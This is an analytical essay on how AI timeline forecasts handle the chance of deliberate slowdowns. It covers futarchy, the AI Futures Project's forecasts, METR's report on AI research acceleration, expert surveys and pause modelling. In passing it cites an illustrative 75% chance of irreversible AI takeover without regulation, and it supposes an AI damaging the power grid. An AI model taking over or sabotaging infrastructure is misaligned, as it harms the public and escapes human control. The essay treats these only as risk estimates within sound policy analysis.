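The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gives an example from a forecasting site where people played for points. They put an 18% chance on somebody launching a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their other forecasts implied 5.4% if it didn't. Two explanations would fit these forecasts equally well. The zone might have made a launch more likely by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into combat, or declaring it might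 have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would also take other dangerous steps.

Dynomight's main target is futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions by conditional market. For instance, traders could bet on a company's share price if the board fires the chief executive and on the share price if it keeps him, and the board would choose the option with the higher price. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that the flaw remains even when prices alone decide and no official's hidden motives are involved. The essay's example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it is flipped and lands heads. The coin with the higher-priced contract is flipped, and bets on the other coin are refunded.

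Coin A is the better coin to flip, but traders should pay more for coin B. Buyers of B win if it always lands heads, and if traders find out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran a real market on this setup. Traders bid coin B well above coin A until the day before trading closed, when Bailey revealed which way B always lands.

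Hanson accepts part of this. He calls the problem "decision selection bias" and had already listed it in *Conditional Markets*, a set of lecture slides from 2002. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he says the conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't include, and he thinks serious cases are rare. To reduce the bias, he suggests letting insiders trade, announcing exactly when the decision will happen, and rejecting perhaps 5% of winning proposals at random. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he agrees that the coin markets produce badly biased prices. He attributes this to the order of events, in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and then somebody decides. He advises avoiding that order.

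Bailey's market partly supports him, because its prices were accurate by the time it closed. But *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the remedies fail even when traders have no outside information to worry about. Its main example is a proposal to build a huge bronze bull in Times Square, which would do the economy slightly more harm than good. If traders expect the market to approve such extravagance only in good times, they treat approval as a sign of good times and price the "approve" contract above the alternative, so the city builds the bull. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would remove only 5% of this effect.

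Real-world evidence is thin. In the mid-2000s, Ford let employees bet on whether customers would like proposed car features if the company tested them. Features that traded at low or middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. The bronze-bull essay suggests that traders assumed any feature Ford tested must have some merit. But Ford may have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them, and the essay calls the evidence circumstantial.

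The outcome of the argument about futarchy hardly matters for AI timelines, because Hanson's remedies need a decision-maker who can follow them. A company's board can open the market to insiders and vote on a fixed day, but the decision to slow AI down could come from any of several governments or companies, on a date nobody knows in advance. In a market on AI milestones, traders would also set a price before everyone saw how fast AI was improving, and only then would somebody decide whether to slow it down, which is the order of events Hanson warns against.

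For decisions with no fixed date, Hanson suggests treating each moment as a separate choice between acting now and waiting. Applied here, a new market would open every month to forecast when the milestone will arrive if no slowdown begins that month. Little new information arrives within a month, so there would be little selection. But the price would still reflect slowdowns that might begin later, so it would be closer to an unconditional forecast than to a forecast for development at full speed.

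Randomizing works when someone can do it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the best-looking option doesn't reliably reward honest forecasts, but choosing partly at random can. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a way to bet on whether scientific findings would hold up if the studies were repeated. The organizers select studies at random to repeat and divide each payoff by the study's chance of selection, so bets on a study with a 5% chance pay twenty times as much. Traders then do best to bet as if every study would be repeated.

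In theory, the same correction would also fix the market on the milestone. There is no slowdown in 40% of fast worlds and 90% of slow worlds, so bets would be multiplied by 1/0.4, or 2.5, in fast worlds and by 1/0.9 in slow ones. The 20 fast worlds without a slowdown then count as 50, and so do the 45 slow ones. The milestone's 18 fast arrivals count as 45 and its 9 slow arrivals as 10, which gives 55 out of 100, the full-speed figure. But nobody is going to decide by lottery whether the world pauses AI. Somebody would have to establish afterwards which kind of world it had been and how likely a slowdown was in each kind, and traders who could agree on that would have little need for the market.

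### Early dates move a little, late dates move a lot

Slowdowns change some parts of a forecast much more than others. The earlier example has a 60% chance of no delay, a 25% chance of a two-year delay and a 15% chance of a ten-year delay. We can assume that the 20% chance of arrival after 2030 at full speed is spread evenly over 2031 to 2035.

| | Full speed | Unconditional | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
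| 10% chance by | end of April 2027 | July 2027 | under 3 months |
| 50% chance by (median) | October 2028 | January 2030 | 15 months |
| 90% chance by | mid-2033 | February 2038 | over 4½ years |

The early date hardly moves because the no-slowdown scenario alone can bring the overall probability to 10%. The probability within that scenario only has to reach about 17%, since 0.6 × 17% is about 10%, and the full-speed curve climbs from 10% to 17% in less than three months. The late date moves more because the first two scenarios can contribute at most 85%, even if the milestone is certain to have arrived in both. The rest has to come from the ten-year delay, which produces no arrivals before 2037.

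The early probabilities do fall a good deal, however, with the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 dropping from 30% to 18%. Very early arrival is therefore less of a worry, but it could still happen nearly as soon as the full-speed forecast suggests.

The median also stops responding to the length of a delay once the delay is long enough. In the example it would still be January 2030 if the ten-year delay lasted twenty years, or forever. The mean would change. The average delay is 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 2 years, and it becomes 3.5 years if the long slowdown lasts twenty. If the long slowdown were permanent, there would be no date by which the milestone had a 90% chance of arriving, because the curve would never rise above 85%. Two forecasters could publish the same unconditional median while one thought a slowdown might last a decade and the other thought it might never end. (Some surveys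 hide such differences by asking only about cases in which AGI arrives before 2100.)

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Such a plan sets an earliest date instead of adding a fixed delay. If it succeeded, systems that would otherwise have arrived in 2029 and 2035 would both arrive no earlier than 2040. A forecaster who gave the plan a 15% chance of success would therefore put at least 15% of her probability on 2040 or later, however easy she thought the engineering was.

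Possible slowdowns push back a forecast's 90% date more when its late tail is short. The full-speed forecasts for AC that the group published in August show this when combined with the invented slowdown chances. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030, and a 15% chance of a ten-year delay would move his 90% date to 2037 or later. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. His curve is probably close to a straight line by then, so the slowdowns would push that date back by only about two years, the average delay.

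## What published AI forecasts assume

Readers need to know whether a forecast is conditional or unconditional before they can convert it to the other kind, but forecasters often don't say. Many give a date without stating a condition. Others state a condition that has little to do with a deliberate slowdown, such as science continuing normally or AGI arriving at all. In 2026 the AI Futures Project found that its members had been answering different questions.

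### The AI Futures Project changes its question

The group publishes supplementary materials that explain how its forecasters get from the model to their final dates. Until August 2026, these materials implied that the forecasters adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, which would make the dates unconditional. That month, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they "hadn't thought much about this" and that "some of us were explicitly assuming the opposite". They did not say which forecasters had made which assumption.

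The AI Futures Project's earlier dates are hard to interpret because it stated no condition for them. In April it put the median for the Automated Coder (AC) at mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The two-year gap, which most readers would take for a disagreement about technology, could also reflect different assumptions about slowdowns. They disagreed about the technology by less than two years if only Lifland was allowing for slowdowns, and by more if only Kokotajlo was.

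The changes in each person's date were easier to interpret than the dates themselves. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over the previous three months, and he gave technical reasons based on the "time horizon". The research nonprofit METR uses this term for how long a programming task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Kokotajlo now thought that the horizon doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an AC would need a horizon of one year instead of three. If his private assumption about slowdowns hadn't changed, the earlier date meant that he expected faster technical progress.

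In August the group decided to make only full-speed forecasts from then on, and it edited the supplementary materials to match. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AC were now each about half a year earlier than in April, and the group described its timelines as slightly shorter. But a forecaster who stopped allowing for slowdowns would also move his date earlier, without learning anything new about AI. In the invented example above, allowing for slowdowns added 15 months to the median, so the switch to full-speed forecasts could explain the whole six-month shift. An outsider can't tell how much of the shift it does explain.

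### Why the August model gives full-speed dates

The August model has no input for a law or a war. Its simplest version extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and needs only three numbers:

months until AC = D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)].

U is the uplift today, A is the uplift at which AI would count as an AC, and D is the number of months in which "uplift minus one" doubles. The formula subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were U = 2, A = 20 and D = 5. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028 as the date for an AC.

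Each number is uncertain. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR study and a survey of Anthropic's employees. The study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey average was 4. For the doubling time, Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group raised this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo raised it again to 5, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Using 3.5 months instead of 5 in the formula moves AC from May 2028 to November 2027.

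The full model includes more factors, such as AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. It can also estimate the AC date from METR's time horizons or from the leading AI company's revenue, and for Kokotajlo all three methods gave similar dates. None of the three includes the chance of a slowdown.

The forecasters' final adjustments didn't add that chance either. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a pace that would put AC in mid-2027. Lifland moved his later, for the same reasons as with the 2025 model. Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he reduced its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

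### METR's report and the November update

The evidence that most changed the group's forecasts came from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They published their conclusions on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

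METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

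Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work. They said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If the company's progress only doubled, either the employees overestimated their speedup or something other than their labor was limiting the research. METR found the self-reports hard to interpret.

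Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also cautioned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. One skeptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much".

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments that could stop AI progress over the following 12 months. It saw no significant ones, though its view had changed several times during the investigation. It did not forecast whether anybody would slow AI down, so a forecaster who starts from these findings will arrive at a date that assumes no slowdown unless she adds the chance of one herself.

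Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This fits METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. He had also given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

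They compared several ways of estimating the date.

| Method | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
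| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Some of these methods also make technical assumptions. The first assumes that automation doesn't accelerate progress any further, so its date would be too late if automation does. Davidson's model assumes a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development through better software alone. If that can't happen, his model's date would be too early.

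The last method conditions on evidence in the way a full-speed forecast should. The group kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. It made sense to treat this speedup as evidence because METR had observed something like it, whereas the absence of a slowdown in 2027 was only an assumption. But few runs passed the filter, and the group acknowledged that it didn't yet know why its model had been so wrong in August, so the February date deserves less confidence than its precision suggests. When the group also required the speedup to have been 1.2 times in May, the predicted date was later.

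The November post states its condition as "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but Kokotajlo's remark about an intelligence explosion "happening in 2027 after all", quoted in Mother Jones, omits it. As in August, the group calls its forecasts all-things-considered even though they are conditional. In the post, the sentence after that condition gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. The condition presumably applies there too, though it isn't repeated, because a slowdown that delayed SAR would almost certainly delay TED-AI.

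Suppose a reader accepts that range, but thinks that in 20% of the futures where TED-AI would otherwise arrive before 2028, somebody would slow development enough to prevent that. Her unconditional range is then 28–52%. The condition changes her forecast by much less than the forecasters disagree with each other.

Kokotajlo's August and November forecasts for SAR both exclude deliberate slowdowns, so they can be compared more safely than his April and August dates for AC. Most of the change between them must come from what he learned about the technology, though he may have misinterpreted the evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are weak evidence about TED-AI because they concern only AI's effect on AI research. An AI could become superhuman at that research and still lack the data it needs to match experts in other fields.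 He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. Both objections are about the technology and would apply even if everyone agreed that there would be no slowdown.

### Conditions in forecasts by bloggers and companies

A forecaster can change the condition from one sentence to the next. In November, Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under, and presented this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. He stated no condition in that sentence, but his next one, about the end of 2028, includes "if we do nothing to slow down".

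If the first number were unconditional, there might be no disagreement. A 55% chance of SAR arriving in 2027 at full speed, with a 15% chance that a slowdown would prevent it, gives an unconditional chance of 0.55 × 0.85, or 47%. But his remark that collective action would lengthen timelines suggests that he left such action out of both numbers, and that he really expects slower technical progress than the AI Futures Project does.

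AI companies' statements are often less explicit about their assumptions. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". By "powerful" it meant, among other things, matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this passage, though its author doubts the prediction. Taken literally, the forecast is unconditional, because Anthropic said that such systems would emerge, not just that they could. But a company writing about its own technology may not have thought about wars or new laws, just as the AI Futures Project had not.

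OpenAI has set a target date of March 2028 for building an AI researcher, according to The Indian Express. A target is neither a conditional nor an unconditional forecast, because a company can aim for a date that it has only a 30% chance of meeting.

Other statements assume that a trend will continue. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation. He found that Claude, Anthropic's AI, would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. People often qualify such results with "if the trend holds". This condition differs from full speed and can give either an earlier or a later date.

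A forecast that assumes a trend holds can give an earlier date than one that assumes AI development continues at full speed, because a trend can break for technical reasons even at full speed. Suppose a trend reaches some milestone in December 2027, and a forecaster sees a 40% chance that a data shortage will break it before then. If the trend holds, the milestone arrives in December 2027. At full speed, it has only a 60% chance of arriving by then, assuming that progress never runs ahead of the trend. But if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, progress may well run ahead of the trend, and then the full-speed date could be earlier. A trend also reflects whatever held companies back during the measurement period, including any pauses.

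### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group tells them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the same words in a survey about a decade earlier.

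In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report the results of AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The abstract includes the forecast's condition, "If science continues undisrupted".

The condition clearly excludes a world war that closes universities and chip factories, but it is less clear whether it excludes laws such as a ban on training large AI models. A ban would certainly disrupt AI research, but physicists and biologists would carry on as before, so a respondent could reasonably say that "human scientific activity" had continued. Some researchers may therefore have ignored the chance of a ban while others counted it. If most of them counted it, AI Impacts asked almost the opposite question to the one the AI Futures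 Project asked in November, which assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" and so excluded a ban but not a war.

This ambiguity probably matters less than other features of the survey. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do all of it better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two questions sound nearly equivalent. Since wording can change the answer this much, it would be a mistake to attribute a difference of a few years between this survey and another forecast to the condition about science.

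### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. One of its best-known questions is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The question sets no conditions, so the forecasts are unconditional. A participant who expects fast technical progress but also a long international pause should give a late date, because the pause would affect her score.

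The Metaculus question also depends on when a system is publicly announced, whereas AC, SAR and TED-AI depend on what exists inside a company. If a company built such a system in March and kept it secret until November, the right answer would be November. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, which TED-AI could be unable to do. A Metaculus date later than a TED-AI date might therefore reflect secrecy, robotics or slowdowns, and it's impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

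Metaculus also hosts conditional questions, whose conditions are explicit. But Metaculus annuls these questions if the condition turns out to be false, so they have the same flaw as conditional markets that refund their traders.

### When the condition is that AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

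This condition excludes only futures in which AGI comes after 2100 or never, whether because it was too hard or because people prevented it. Excluding them makes the median earlier, as assuming full speed usually does, but for a different reason. The condition still allows slowdowns, such as a future in which governments pause AI for thirty years and AGI arrives in 2065.

To find the unconditional median, let G(t) be the chance of AGI by date t if it arrives before 2100. For any date before 2100, the unconditional chance is

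P(T ≤ t) = 0.8 × G(t).

The unconditional probability equals 50% when G(t) is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, so the unconditional median is the date when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%. That date must be later than 2050. How much later depends on the shape of the curve. If it rose in a straight line from 50% in 2050 to 70% in 2066, it would reach 62.5% in 2060.

The 80% and 2050 figures are each the median of many people's answers. The expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other, so multiplying the two medians doesn't generally give the same result as calculating each expert's product and taking the median.

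| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if before 2100 | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the middle expert's unconditional forecast is 25%. So the 62.5% figure is only an approximation for the panel as a whole. To get the real median, the Institute would have to calculate each expert's unconditional forecast and then take the median of those.

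### A forecast that includes every derailment

In 2023 Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043. They defined this as AI that could do nearly any human task, including physical ones, for $25 an hour or less. Their forecast is unusual because it is unconditional and shows the allowance for each kind of slowdown separately. They listed ten events that would all have to happen, estimated the probability of each assuming the previous ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

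| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
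| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five rows are mainly about technology and production, and the last five are about derailments. Dividing the result by the probability in a derailment's row removes that derailment from the forecast.

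| Derailments removed | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40% |
| regulation | 0.57% |
| regulation and AI-caused delay | 0.63% |
| all five | 1.06% |

The second and third rows correspond roughly to "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Which one is closer depends on whether the delay caused by AI is deliberate. A pause imposed by governments after an AI accident would be deliberate, but a delay caused by an AI damaging the power grid would not. The last row is closest to assuming maximum effort, although a crash program might also improve the odds in some of the first five rows.

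Division works here because Sanders and Allyn-Feuer estimated the chance of avoiding each derailment assuming that the technical steps had succeeded. It failed in the earlier example of fast and slow worlds, where dividing the unconditional 27% by the 65% chance of no slowdown gave 42% instead of the correct full-speed figure of 55%. The 65% was an average over all worlds, including those where the milestone would not have arrived anyway. The number that matches Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's estimates is the share of worlds without a slowdown among the 55 where the milestone would have arrived at full speed. That share is 27 out of 55, or 49%, and dividing 27% by 49% gives 55%.

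Removing all five derailments would raise the estimated chance of transformative AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to only about 1%. The estimate is low mainly because Sanders and Allyn-Feuer were pessimistic about the technology. Changing just their 16% for running costs to 100% would raise it to 2.5%. So counting derailments such as wars does not explain why their estimate is so far below forecasts that AGI will probably arrive in the 2030s.

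One critic objected that the method requires success at every step, so it leaves out futures in which a great success at one step makes up for a failure at another. For example, much more efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. They replied that each probability already took the earlier successes into account. That answers a different objection, that they treated the steps as independent, but it doesn't fully answer this one. If AGI could arrive without all five technical steps, the full-speed chance is higher than 1.06%, and the unconditional chance is probably higher than 0.4% too.

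### Which forecasts can be compared

| Forecast | Milestone | Stated condition | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | none | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AC | none | medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AC | "as fast as is technically feasible" | medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
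| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | SAR | "as fast as is technically feasible" | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | "no substantial deliberate slowdown" | probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | the same, by implication | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | none in the sentence, but probably no slowdown | under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Impacts survey, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | science continues "without major negative disruption" | 50% by 2047 |
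| Metaculus | First general AI system, publicly announced | none | changes as users update |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | AGI arrives before 2100 | median of 2050 |
| Sanders and Allyn-Feuer, 2023 | Nearly any human task for $25 an hour | none | 0.4% by 2043 |

The three August forecasts for AC are the easiest to compare, because they share a milestone, a condition and a publication date. Kokotajlo's August forecast for SAR can also be compared with the group's November one, because their conditions differ mainly in that the first might exclude a war or a recession and the second doesn't. Mowshowitz's forecast for SAR is comparable with both if he was leaving out slowdowns.

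The dates 2047 and 2050 are the most likely to mislead, because they look like agreement between two groups of experts. The groups answered almost three years apart, about different milestones, and under conditions that exclude different futures. Both unconditional medians would probably be later, and the published dates don't show that they would still be three years apart.

Anthropic, Metaculus, and Sanders and Allyn-Feuer state no condition for their forecasts, but they are forecasting different things. An AI that matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could meet Anthropic's definition even if it couldn't assemble a model car or do a plumber's job for $25 an hour.

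## Arguments for assuming technically feasible speed

When the AI Futures Project adopted full-speed forecasts in August 2026, it explained the choice in one sentence, calling them "more informative" than forecasts that try to account for slowdowns. It did not say what they were more informative about. Three arguments could support the claim. Full-speed forecasts separate evidence about technology from evidence about politics. They give policymakers a baseline for measuring a slowdown. And if an alarming forecast provokes a slowdown, the slowdown doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

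### Separating technology from politics

The argument for dividing the work has three premises:

1. Judging how fast AI research can go takes different evidence and skills from judging whether anyone will hold it back.
2. A forecast that mixes the two judgments hides which of them has changed.
3. Slowdowns are so hard to predict that a forecaster who allows for them adds more error than information.

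If all three are true, AI forecasters should publish full-speed dates and leave slowdowns to somebody else.

The first premise is mostly right. A forecaster can estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by studying computing power, test scores and programmers' productivity, but to predict a pause she has to follow bills, elections and diplomacy. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic avoided many such subjects by assuming no government or self-imposed slowdown, no significant supply-chain disruption, and no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war.

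Still, slowdowns are probably likelier when AI advances quickly, so whoever forecasts the politics needs the technical forecast first.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose a forecaster publishes only her unconditional chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2028. The middle column below shows the chance that a slowdown prevents it from arriving by then, if it otherwise would have.

| | Full-speed chance | Chance that a slowdown prevents it | Unconditional chance |
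|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| July | 60% | 40% | 36% |

She now expects much faster technical progress and a much stronger political response, but her published figure hasn't changed, so readers would assume she had learned nothing in six months.

Separate figures also help people find out what they disagree about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, models or values. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

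Someone could accept objections to a scenario's politics without changing her view of how fast the technology can advance. One reader's response to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a small example. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments follow a "Plan A" that delays superintelligence until 2040. The reader praised its step-by-step account of AI development but doubted its politics. He thought it assumed that American leaders would come to see AI as inseparable from competition with China by 2028, and that it overlooked the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies.

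The second premise supports publishing the full-speed figure, but it doesn't justify withholding the unconditional one, because a forecaster could publish all three columns of the table and hide nothing. Only the third premise, that slowdowns are too hard to predict, is a reason to publish the full-speed figure alone.

### Are slowdowns too hard to predict?

People who forecast AI already predict slowdowns. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer, for example, allowed for regulation in their estimate. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo estimated how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A and soon changed his estimate. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the group tried to write the most likely course of government involvement into that scenario. Forecasting sites also host political questions, such as the NATO no-fly zone question described earlier. These examples show that people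 can make such forecasts, though not that the forecasts are accurate.

Lifland also describes how easy it is to wrongly ignore slowdowns because none seems imminent. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, "it won't happen this month" is always the best guess, but the chance that it happens within two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. A forecaster who ignores slowdowns could therefore be leaving out something more likely than not.

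In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, not any one company, should determine the pace of AI innovation. By late November, senators were calling for action on AI, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. A week later, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported that Amodei had listed five things AI legislation should include. OpenAI had also suggested measuring progress, in order to pace it, by how well its models predict text before any further training.

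Evidence on the other side included a July Axios report that described a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China, and an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good plan "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

These signals make a slowdown more likely than it was a year earlier, but they are poor evidence about how long it would last. Senators can call for action and then pass a law that only requires outside testing, which might not delay AC at all. A forecaster can make the problem more manageable by asking narrower questions, such as how likely it is that by the end of 2027 the United States will limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and how long such a limit would delay AC.

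Technical forecasting is not obviously easier either, so if difficulty were enough reason to leave something out, forecasters would have to leave out the technology too. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts also badly underestimated the research speedup that it reported in November.

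The third premise is therefore too strong. Someone who knows AI but not politics can reasonably publish only a full-speed forecast, but this does not imply that a slowdown forecast is worthless or that nobody should combine the two.

### Measuring a policy against a path without it

The second argument is that a full-speed forecast is a better baseline for measuring the effect of a law, which is the difference between what happens with the law and what would have happened without it. A full-speed forecast leaves the law out, while an unconditional forecast already includes some chance that the law passes.

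The AI Futures Project used its forecasts this way in *How to pace the US frontier*, published on August 5, eleven days before the update that adopted the full-speed condition. The paper simulates a rule that begins when AC exists and requires AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would improve AI's capabilities as much as another 5% would. It compares progress under this rule with unrestricted progress, using Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median estimates.

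The group also simulates a rule that lets companies use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule allows faster progress than the limits on computing power while AI is less capable, and slower progress once it is more capable. The group prefers to have the extra time late, when the danger is greater and the AIs can help more with safety research. Two rules could delay superintelligence by the same amount but provide the extra time at different stages, so a single date for each would not be enough to choose between them.

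*How to pace the US frontier* also gives an illustrative example in which a full-speed "takeoff", the period between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), lasts 18 months. In this example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% without regulation and about 40% with strict limits on how much risk companies may take. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

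In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses the same example as a baseline for studying international agreements. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Companies keep installing chips during a pause, so the research speed they could reach still doubles every year. The table shows what Gan's equations imply if a pause begins when AC arrives and research resumes at full speed afterward.

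| Length of pause | Further time to TED-AI | Total time from AC to TED-AI | Delay caused by pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 months | 18 months | none |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 20.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 30.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 60 months | 1 month | 61 months | 43 months |

A one-year pause delays TED-AI by only about five months, because research restarts at twice its earlier speed. After a five-year pause, the whole takeoff would take about a month. These numbers depend on the assumed growth rates, but the danger of a fast takeoff after a pause doesn't depend on the exact rates. The AI Futures Project also warns that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. Adding the length of a pause to the old date can give a badly wrong estimate, so estimating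 the effect of a pause requires a model of full-speed progress.

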